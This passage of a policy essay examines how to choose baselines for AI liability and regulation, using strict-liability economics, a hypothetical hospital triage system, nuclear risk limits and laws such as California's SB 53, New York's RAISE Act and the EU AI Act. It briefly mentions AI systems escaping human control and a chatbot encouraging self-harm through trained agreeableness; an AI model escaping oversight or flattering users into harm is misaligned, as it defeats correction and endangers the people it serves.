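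Subtracting a baseline from the payment for each accident is riskier than subtracting it from a yearly total. If the firm pays 100 − b for each accident, where b is the baseline, moderate care saves it 5% of that amount. Since moderate care costs 3, any baseline above 40 removes the firm's incentive to take it.

The baseline also affects whether the firm offers the service at all. Suppose the service is worth 8 to its users. With moderate care its full cost is 13, so society is better off without it. But a firm with a baseline of 10 pays only 3 and goes ahead. If the service replaces another that would have caused 10 of harm anyway, though, it adds no harm, and the firm is right to go ahead. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that strict liability gives firms the right incentives if they pay for the harm their activity causes compared with not engaging in it.

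These two aims conflict when a new system is safer than what it replaces. Subtracting the old harm encourages firms to offer the system but gives them no reason to improve it further. A rule that also paid firms for reducing harm below the baseline would give them a reason, and economists have proposed such a rule for water pollution. But it could be expensive, and a firm could profit from an inflated baseline, as the paper mill did.

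The main objection to a preventable-harm baseline is that someone has to know what the firm could have prevented. Shavell points out that under strict liability a court needs to observe only the harm, while under negligence it must also work out how much care was best and how much the firm took. A preventable-harm baseline requires much of the same extra work. Shavell adds that courts often lack the information to calculate what would have happened with proper care.

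The baseline is easier to choose when the required precaution is known. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, repeats an example in which a stadium needs a 10-foot fence but has a 9-foot one. The owner should pay for damage by balls that cross between 9 and 10 feet, since higher balls would have cleared a 10-foot fence too. For an AI system, nobody may know what precaution was required.

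When in doubt, a regulator concerned mainly with care should set b too low rather than too high. Ben-Shahar explains that making a firm pay for harm it could not have prevented does not usually change how careful it is, though it may drive a worthwhile service out of business. Leaving out preventable harm makes the firm less careful. With b at zero, the rule becomes ordinary strict liability. Courts generally confine that rule to unusual activities such as blasting, a restriction Shavell (2018) argues against in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

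### When the firm can influence the baseline

As long as H is above b, a firm saves the same amount by raising b one unit as by reducing H one unit, so it will do whichever is cheaper. In Shavell's example, if the firm could spend 1 to raise its baseline from 10 to 15, it would do so and take no care, for a total cost of 1 instead of 3. A baseline taken from the firm's own past results also gives the firm a reason to hold back improvements, because reducing harm now would lower its baseline later (the ratchet effect).

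An industry average is harder to manipulate, but a large firm is part of it. If the firm has a share s of the market and its rivals' average harm is R, then

H − b = H − [sH + (1 − s)R] = (1 − s)(H − R)

A firm with 60% of the market therefore keeps only 40% of the incentive. Leaving its own results out of the average solves this.

American hospitals have worked under a rule of this kind since October 2012. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* explains how Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, reduces payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. Medicare applies max(0, H − b) separately to each of six conditions and procedures, so good results on five don't cancel a bad result on the sixth. MedPAC's *The effects of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018) notes that most hospitals received penalties in 2017 because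 an above-average readmission rate for any one of the six was enough. If a hospital had an even chance of an above-average rate for each, independently, it would have a 98% chance of a penalty.

The size of the penalty is also a poor guide to its effect. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* reports an average penalty of $200,000 per hospital, with larger penalties for hospitals that serve disadvantaged patients, but stresses that the incentive depends on how much a hospital can save by preventing one more readmission.

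### Permission to deploy and limits on total danger

Someone deciding whether to put a system into use should compare it with what it would replace. The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden did this with almost 106,000 women, comparing AI-supported reading of scans with the standard reading by two doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support, which suggests that the extra detections were not offset by more missed cancers.

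On this basis, however, a hospital that has neglected its staff could approve a mediocre system and keep it for years when a better one was available. The comparison should therefore include other systems the hospital could realistically install.

A government that wants to limit total danger needs an absolute measure of it across all users. If nobody can estimate the total, the government can at least use a fixed date as the baseline and measure how much the danger has grown since then.

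A limit that applies only to new technology can increase harm by keeping worse, older technology in use. Regulators can reduce this risk by applying the same limit to the old service. A baseline set at a fixed date has another weakness, since the danger on that date may already have been too high.

### A hypothetical hospital

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system helps nurses decide which emergency patients to treat first. With the system, the hospital misses 30 emergencies per 10,000 patients. The harm relative to each baseline is 30 minus the number it would miss per 10,000 under that baseline.

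| Baseline | Missed emergencies | Harm done by the system | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the system arrived | 40 | −10 (a benefit) | Was adopting it right, if staff would have stayed as good? |
| Staff alone now | 48 | −18 (a benefit) | Should the hospital switch it off tomorrow? |
| Careful staff | 25 | +5 (a harm) | Did patients get the care they were owed? |
| Previous version | 28 | +2 (a harm) | Should the hospital undo the update? |
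| Best available system | 22 | +8 (a harm) | What could a better choice of system prevent? |

The verdict on adoption depends on why unaided staff would now miss 48. If patients have become harder to assess, staff would have missed more even without adoption, and adoption prevents 18 misses. If nurses have lost skill by relying on the system, adoption prevents 10.

Evidence on such losses is mixed. Unlike the Polish colonoscopy study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill among 13 Norwegian doctors. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The confidence interval allows for a moderate decline, but not quite as large as the one in Poland. The hospital therefore shouldn't assume either explanation without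 checking its own staff.

The +5 figure is only a starting point for compensation. Careful staff would miss 25 patients, but these may not all be among the 30 missed with the system, so anywhere from 5 to all 30 of those might have been safe with careful staff. If the number is 5, each of the 30 has a 17% chance of being one of them, and their claims would fail the usual 50% test without individual evidence. Experienced nurses could provide that evidence by reviewing each case, seeing only what was known when the patient arrived.

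To compare baselines for deterrence, suppose the supplier pays $100,000 for each missed emergency above the baseline. If the baseline is the best available system, which missed 22, the supplier owes $800,000 for its 30 misses and would save $100,000 for each one it prevented, down to 22. If the baseline is the old staff, it owes nothing, and would still owe nothing if misses rose to 40. Using today's staff would allow eight more misses than that, and would reward the supplier if its own system had weakened the staff. The supplier's previous version missed only 28, so the supplier can hardly claim that it couldn't have matched that number, as it might claim about a rival's 22.

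An absolute limit of 25 missed emergencies per 10,000 patients would rule out both the system and the present staff. Switching the system off would add 18 missed emergencies per 10,000, so to meet the limit the hospital would have to buy the best system or bring its staff up to the careful standard.

The hospital might also have considered waiting for the best system. If it treats 10,000 patients a year, waiting one year with the old staff would lead to 10 extra missed emergencies. The best system would then miss 8 fewer a year than the system the hospital bought, so it would take 15 months to make up for the extra 10. Waiting would be better only if the hospital would otherwise have kept its first choice for more than 27 months, including the year of waiting.

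### Which verdicts survive a margin of error

If each figure comes from a separate group of 10,000 patients, the 95% margin of error for a difference is about 1.96 × √(30 + b). With 100,000 patients in each group, the margin per 10,000 is about a third as large.

| Baseline | Harm | Range with 10,000 patients per group | Range with 100,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before | −10 | −26 to +6 | −15.2 to −4.8 |
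| Staff alone now | −18 | −35 to −1 | −23.5 to −12.5 |
| Careful staff | +5 | −10 to +20 | +0.4 to +9.6 |
| Previous version | +2 | −13 to +17 | −2.7 to +6.7 |
| Best available system | +8 | −6 to +22 | +3.5 to +12.5 |

With the smaller groups, the hospital can conclude only that switching the system off tomorrow would do harm. With the larger groups, it can also conclude that the system does better than the hospital's old staff but worse than careful staff and the best system.

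The comparison with the previous version is still inconclusive. Testing the versions on separate groups would take about 1.1 million patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two missed emergencies per 10,000 patients. Running both versions on the same 100,000 recorded cases would be far more efficient. If, per 10,000 patients, the new version misses five emergencies that the old one catches and catches three that the old one misses, the range for the difference narrows to between +0.2 and +3.8.

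These ranges account only for chance, and the definition of a missed emergency can matter more. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covers 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. Staff rated 331 patients per 10,000 as less urgent than they proved to be, but only 109 per 10,000 under a stricter definition of a meaningful error. The rate varied threefold between hospitals, so using another hospital's rate could reverse any verdict in the table. The study also judged staff by what patients turned out to need, which even a careful nurse could not always have known.

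This makes the verdict against careful staff fragile. It would no longer hold if their true figure were 28 instead of 25, even with the larger groups. The verdict on switching off would hold even if today's staff would miss 36 instead of 48.

Measuring that figure of 48 by turning the system off for 100,000 patients would cause about 180 extra missed emergencies. Having nurses record their own decision before seeing the system's would be safer, although nurses who expect a second opinion may take less care.

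All five comparisons also ignore false alarms, which can worsen crowding. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) projects that AI could prevent 12–38 missed critical cases per 10,000 visits but add 45–120 false alarms. These figures come from a model, not observed patients, but they show why the hospital should count both kinds of error before it decides.

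### A template for reporting a baseline

Medical reviewers already use a checklist called PICOTS (population, intervention, comparator, outcomes, timing and setting), which Ashour and colleagues followed. It covers much of what a baseline report needs, but has no item for who chose the comparison or which others they tried. The template below adds both, with the hospital's decision about next year as an example.

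| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision that the comparison will inform | Whether to keep the system next year |
| Default action | What would happen instead | Nurses assess patients without it, at present staffing |
| Date | When the two worlds diverge, and for how long | January 1, 2027, for one year |
| Population | Whose results count | Every patient who arrives, including those who leave before seeing a doctor |
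| Data | Sources, definitions, sample sizes and margin of error | Nurses' first decisions for 100,000 patients and final decisions for 100,000 others; 18 fewer missed emergencies per 10,000, range 12.5 to 23.5; false alarms reported separately |
| Alternatives tried | Every other baseline, with its result | Old staff −10, careful staff +5, previous version +2, best system +8 |
| Who chose it | Names, interests and the date of the choice | The hospital's safety committee, before it saw any results and without the supplier |

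A patient's claim for compensation would need a separate form, in which the default action is what careful staff would have done and the starting point is the date of the visit.

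## Writing a baseline into law and regulation

A legislature has to choose a baseline for companies, products and disputes that don't exist yet, whereas a hospital can choose a different one for each decision. Several AI laws already contain a baseline, usually in a definition.

### Information that people could find elsewhere

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

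AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the bill's text, which covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

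An exclusion sets the baseline. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" outside foundation models. A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot, so developers can't use existing models to excuse new ones. But the baseline changes as more information becomes public. If someone posts a dangerous protocol on a public website in 2027, the risk from a model that repeats it stops counting that day, even though criminals can now get the protocol from both the website and the model.

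The exclusion leaves two questions open. The first is how to treat advice that combines public facts. A model might explain why a particular experiment failed using only facts from published papers, although no paper contains the diagnosis. Read literally, the exclusion doesn't cover that answer, because nothing similar is public, but a developer might reply that every fact in it is public. An uplift trial with an internet-only control group would be better evidence than a search for matching text, since it measures whether combining the facts helps. The second question is whether a web page written by AI is a source "other than a foundation model". If it is, answers from a rival's model can become part of the baseline once someone posts them online.

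*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and that it will take effect on January 1, 2027.

The final version aligns several definitions with California's. The January bill behind it, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same exclusion for public information. The bill also lets a developer argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm, so a rival's model could still come up in court.

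In New York, the baseline helps decide what a company must assess and report, not what it pays after a catastrophe. The law penalizes missing or misleading documents, unreported incidents and failure to follow the company's own plan, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### The most advanced models in the EU

The EU's AI Act compares models with one another. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

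That number stays the same until the European Commission changes it, but the definition depends on which models are "most advanced", and the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat that as a level that will change over time. Suppose the best model of 2025 scores 60 on a test of dangerous abilities and the best of 2027 scores 90. A company that releases a model scoring 60 in 2027 can argue that it is not among the most advanced, although it would help a criminal as much as the 2025 model did.

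*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this a "moving target problem" and warns that existing models could lose their classification while their risks stay the same. Under the guidelines, the Commission judges a model at the time its developer notifies it, so the problem is clearest for new models that are less capable than the leading ones. A moving definition focuses regulators on the abilities that society has had least time to prepare for, but it stops covering older abilities without anyone checking whether society has prepared for them.

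The word "specific" in the definition adds a comparison between models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* concludes that a risk qualifies only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. On this reading, the definition is a test of marginal risk, so a danger that is equally high in both doesn't count.

Comparing a model's error rate with its predecessor's can miss a rise in the total number of false answers. The paper cites error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. If GPT-4 gives three times as many answers, it gives 87 false ones for every 40 from GPT-3.5, even though each answer is less likely to be false.

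The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A separate amendment simplified parts of the Act. It has applied since July 27, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The last rules for high-risk AI systems now start in August 2028.

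*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the compute threshold, which was based on the technology of 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but lists the criteria for systemic risk among the items to postpone. Raising the threshold alone would remove the presumption of systemic risk from many lagging models without anyone deciding that they were safe.

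### Intent in Texas and unpublished tests in Washington

Texas took the opposite approach. Its AI law, also in force since January 1, 2026, is part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* and prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove an intent to discriminate.

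Suppose a recruitment program rejects 30% of qualified women and 15% of qualified men. Under a results-only rule, a court would have to decide whether to compare the program with equal treatment or with the recruiters it replaced, who might have rejected 40% of the women. A Texas court would instead look for evidence of what the company intended. Texas law sets the penalties, which are between $80,000 and $200,000 for a violation the company can't cure, so the court doesn't need a baseline to calculate them either.

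Requiring intent makes the law more predictable for companies, but it doesn't cover harm that nobody intended, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm because its developer trained it to be agreeable. The state attorney general can still demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, which could reveal what the company compared the system against.

Nobody outside the federal government can examine its approach in the same way. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The public therefore can't tell whether testers compare a model with web search, with earlier models or with nothing.

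### A fixed date or a moving one

A baseline fixed to a date makes gradual worsening visible. If the date is before the rule was proposed, companies also can't inflate the baseline, as the paper mill did. But the world can change so much that the baseline is no longer a useful comparison. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 measured most countries' greenhouse gas emissions against 1990. Russia agreed to stay at its 1990 level, but its emissions had already fallen by roughly a third as Soviet industry collapsed. The target therefore required no further cuts and left Russia with surplus allowances to sell.

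A rule that limits growth from a fixed baseline also needs a way to allocate the allowed growth. In the earlier example of a 20% cap, the first three releases fit under the limit and an identical fourth does not. Companies would have a reason to release early, and those that did would be protected from later competitors. A regulator could divide the allowance among companies or make it expire, but it would then be deciding who may compete.

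A moving baseline avoids this problem and shows what the next release would change, but it allows drift, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Legislators can reduce the conflict between the two baselines by using the fixed date to limit total harm and the current state of the market to judge a single release.

### One baseline or several

With a single baseline, companies know what they must prove. Several baselines provide more information, but a law that uses them has to specify what happens when their results conflict. Suppose a safe model has a 10% chance of failing each of three independent tests, one for each baseline. If it must pass all three, it has a 27% chance of being refused approval. If passing any one is enough, a dangerous model with a 20% chance of passing each test has a 49% chance of approval.

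It is usually better to use one baseline to determine each legal consequence and require companies to publish their results under the other baselines. The public can then see when a company passes only because of the official baseline.

### Who chooses the baseline

A regulator has no product to sell, but it knows less about the models than their developers do and may act slowly, as the EU's threshold shows. Standards bodies can bring in outside engineers but are not necessarily faster. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk AI and published the first one only in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

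California and New York leave much of the choice of baseline to developers, who define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Developers know their models best and can adapt quickly, but they gain from a lenient comparison. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company might violate that rule if it announced "no added risk" without revealing that it had compared its model only with the model's predecessor.

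A regulator could publish a default baseline and let a company propose another, with reasons, before testing begins. Letting companies choose from several approved methods would be riskier, because they could pick the one that made their results look best, just as forest projects could choose whichever approved method earned them the most carbon credits.

### Who has to prove the comparison

When the evidence is weak, the burden of proof can decide the case. Suppose the completion rate for a dangerous task is 20% both with and without a new model, and the law permits an increase of at most five percentage points.

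| People per group | Measured increase | 95% margin | If the regulator must prove an excessive increase | If the developer must rule one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 points | ±11 points | Release | No release yet |
| 1,000 | 0 points | ±3.5 points | Release | Release |

A developer gains by running a small trial that can't detect much if the regulator has the burden of proof, whereas a larger trial improves the developer's chances if the burden is its own. This is a good reason to give the burden to whoever controls the model and the data. The drawback is that the release of useful models may be delayed for lack of evidence that small companies can't afford to produce, and some risks are too rare for any trial to rule out.

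The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above a compute threshold poses systemic risk, and the developer has to show otherwise. Under the Commission's guidelines, planned safeguards don't exempt a model, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The developer's duties continue while the Commission reviews a challenge, which removes the incentive to prolong the dispute. The EU's new product liability directive similarly shifts part of the burden of proof to the defendant in injury cases.

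Texas does the reverse by presuming that a defendant used reasonable care. Companies therefore don't have to prove that they did, but they usually hold the evidence that would rebut the presumption.

### Keeping the evidence and revising the rule

A comparison with an earlier model becomes impossible if nobody can run that model any more. California and New York require a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. Under the EU's AI Act, a foreign developer's European representative must keep technical documentation for ten years. These rules preserve documents, but not necessarily the model that someone would need to check them or make the comparison.

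A law that expects comparisons to remain possible should require companies to keep:

- the weights of each reference model, with the software and tools used to test it;
- the instructions, individual results and recruitment records of control groups;
- measurements of how people performed before they began using the system;
- the rejected baselines, with their results and the dates of the decisions.

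Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A legal duty would also need to cover companies that close. An outside custodian would need strong security, because thieves could steal old weights or the weapon plans that participants wrote in a trial.

The law must also specify who can revise the baseline. According to the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and would take effect only if legislators acted on them. The department must review the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not the exclusion for public information. New York's new office can write rules itself, including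 additional reporting requirements, so it could probably order developers to disclose their baselines without a new law.

Agencies can revise a baseline faster than legislatures can, but frequent changes make long projects harder to plan and give companies more opportunities to lobby. Scheduled reviews, with an emergency procedure for sudden advances, limit both problems. After each revision, companies should also report against the old baseline, so that earlier increases in harm remain visible.

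### What an absolute limit requires

The main alternative is to limit the total risk without subtracting a baseline. Nuclear regulators use core-damage frequency, which is how often they expect an accident to damage a reactor's fuel severely. The usual American benchmark for existing reactors is one such accident per 10,000 years of operation. That benchmark supports the broader goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident.

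Engineers can't wait 10,000 years to check a reactor, so they add up the possible sequences of failures. In a simplified example, a plant loses outside power once in 25 years, each of its two backup generators fails to start 2% of the time, and operators then fail to restore cooling in time in one case out of ten. If the generators fail independently, the frequency is

0.04 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.6 in a million per year

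If a tenth of generator failures have a cause, such as a flood, that disables both generators, the frequency is almost six times as high. In 2011, a tsunami at Fukushima disabled backup power for several reactors at once, and three of them melted down.

Such estimates are imperfect even for a mature industry. Power reactors have had five well-known core-damage accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one every 4,000. That rate is more than twice the American benchmark, although the benchmark didn't govern all those reactors. The calculations can still reveal weak points. A 1975 American study drew attention to small leaks and operator error, and both were part of the accident at Three Mile Island four years later.

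A limit per reactor also doesn't cap the total number of accidents. If each reactor averaged one accident per 10,000 years, the roughly 95 American reactors would together average about one a century, and 950 would average about one a decade. A limit per AI model would have the same weakness.

### Whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough

SB 53 already supplies part of what an AI limit would need, a definition of the event to count. Regulators would also need to know how often people attempt such an attack, how often they get past a model's safeguards and how much the model then helps. Suppose the best estimates are ten attempts a year, 5% and one extra success per 100 attempts:

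10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.005 attacks a year

Together, the three estimates imply one attack in 200 years. If each could independently be ten times too high or too low, the plausible range runs from one attack in about 11,000 years to one in four years. A limit of one attack in 1,000 years would fall well inside that range, so neither the company nor the regulator could show whether the model complied.

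Engineers narrow such ranges by testing thousands of pumps and generators. The ranges for AI risk are harder to narrow this way because criminals adapt their behaviour, and a new model may differ more from the last one than one generator differs from another. An absolute limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe would therefore give false precision today, though estimating that probability can still show which steps need better safeguards.

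Absolute limits are much more practical where harm is frequent enough to measure. A regulator can already limit serious injuries per million miles for driverless cars, or missed emergencies per 10,000 patients for a hospital's AI system. Britain could also express its standard of a careful and competent driver as a limit of this kind.

### A ceiling with a marginal test beneath it

American nuclear regulators combine the two methods when a plant owner wants to change a reactor's design or operation. Under their guidance, they consider both the increase in core-damage frequency and the total.

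| Increase per year of operation | Regulators' usual approach |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Consider the change unless the total may be well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Consider it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Normally refuse |

Owners must also track the cumulative effect of their changes, so they can't divide a large increase into many small ones. The regulators separately require safety margins and several layers of protection, even when a change meets the numerical criteria.

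For AI, the ceiling could apply to a measurable substitute for total risk. If 20% of novices complete a standard laboratory task with the tools of 2023, a law could set a ceiling of 30% for the tools now available to the public, including the new model. Below the ceiling, a model that raised the rate from 21% to 27% would need closer examination than one that raised it to 22%, and its release could be delayed. A model that took the rate above the ceiling could not be released, however small the increase it caused. The EU Code uses reference models for a different purpose, to reduce the testing a developer must do.

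The law would also have to cover the case where existing models already exceed the ceiling. Nobody can recall an open model, so refusing every new release might accomplish little. Regulators could still refuse models that raised the rate further, and they could reduce the danger in other ways, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The ceiling would be only a substitute, because success on a laboratory task doesn't show how many people will attempt an attack.

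### Regulating conduct when no baseline is credible

For some risks, even a substitute baseline is hard to find. No trial can safely measure how often a new AI system would escape human control outside the laboratory. Legislators can instead require conduct that an inspector can check, such as outside testing before release, protection of model weights, prompt incident reports and a working way to shut a model down. Harrington's proposal to ban pricing programs that punish price cuts takes the same approach.

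An advantage of such rules is that an inspector can establish a violation, such as a company missing New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, without estimating what would have happened otherwise. But a company can follow every rule and still do great harm, or spend money on precautions that no longer help. Under SB 53, for example, a developer could comply by following a weak plan that it wrote itself.

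Conduct rules therefore work best alongside liability for injuries that courts can trace. New York's bill, the RAISE Act, preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so complying with it wouldn't by itself defeat an injured person's claim. A court hearing that claim would choose its own baseline, with the advantage of knowing who was hurt and how.
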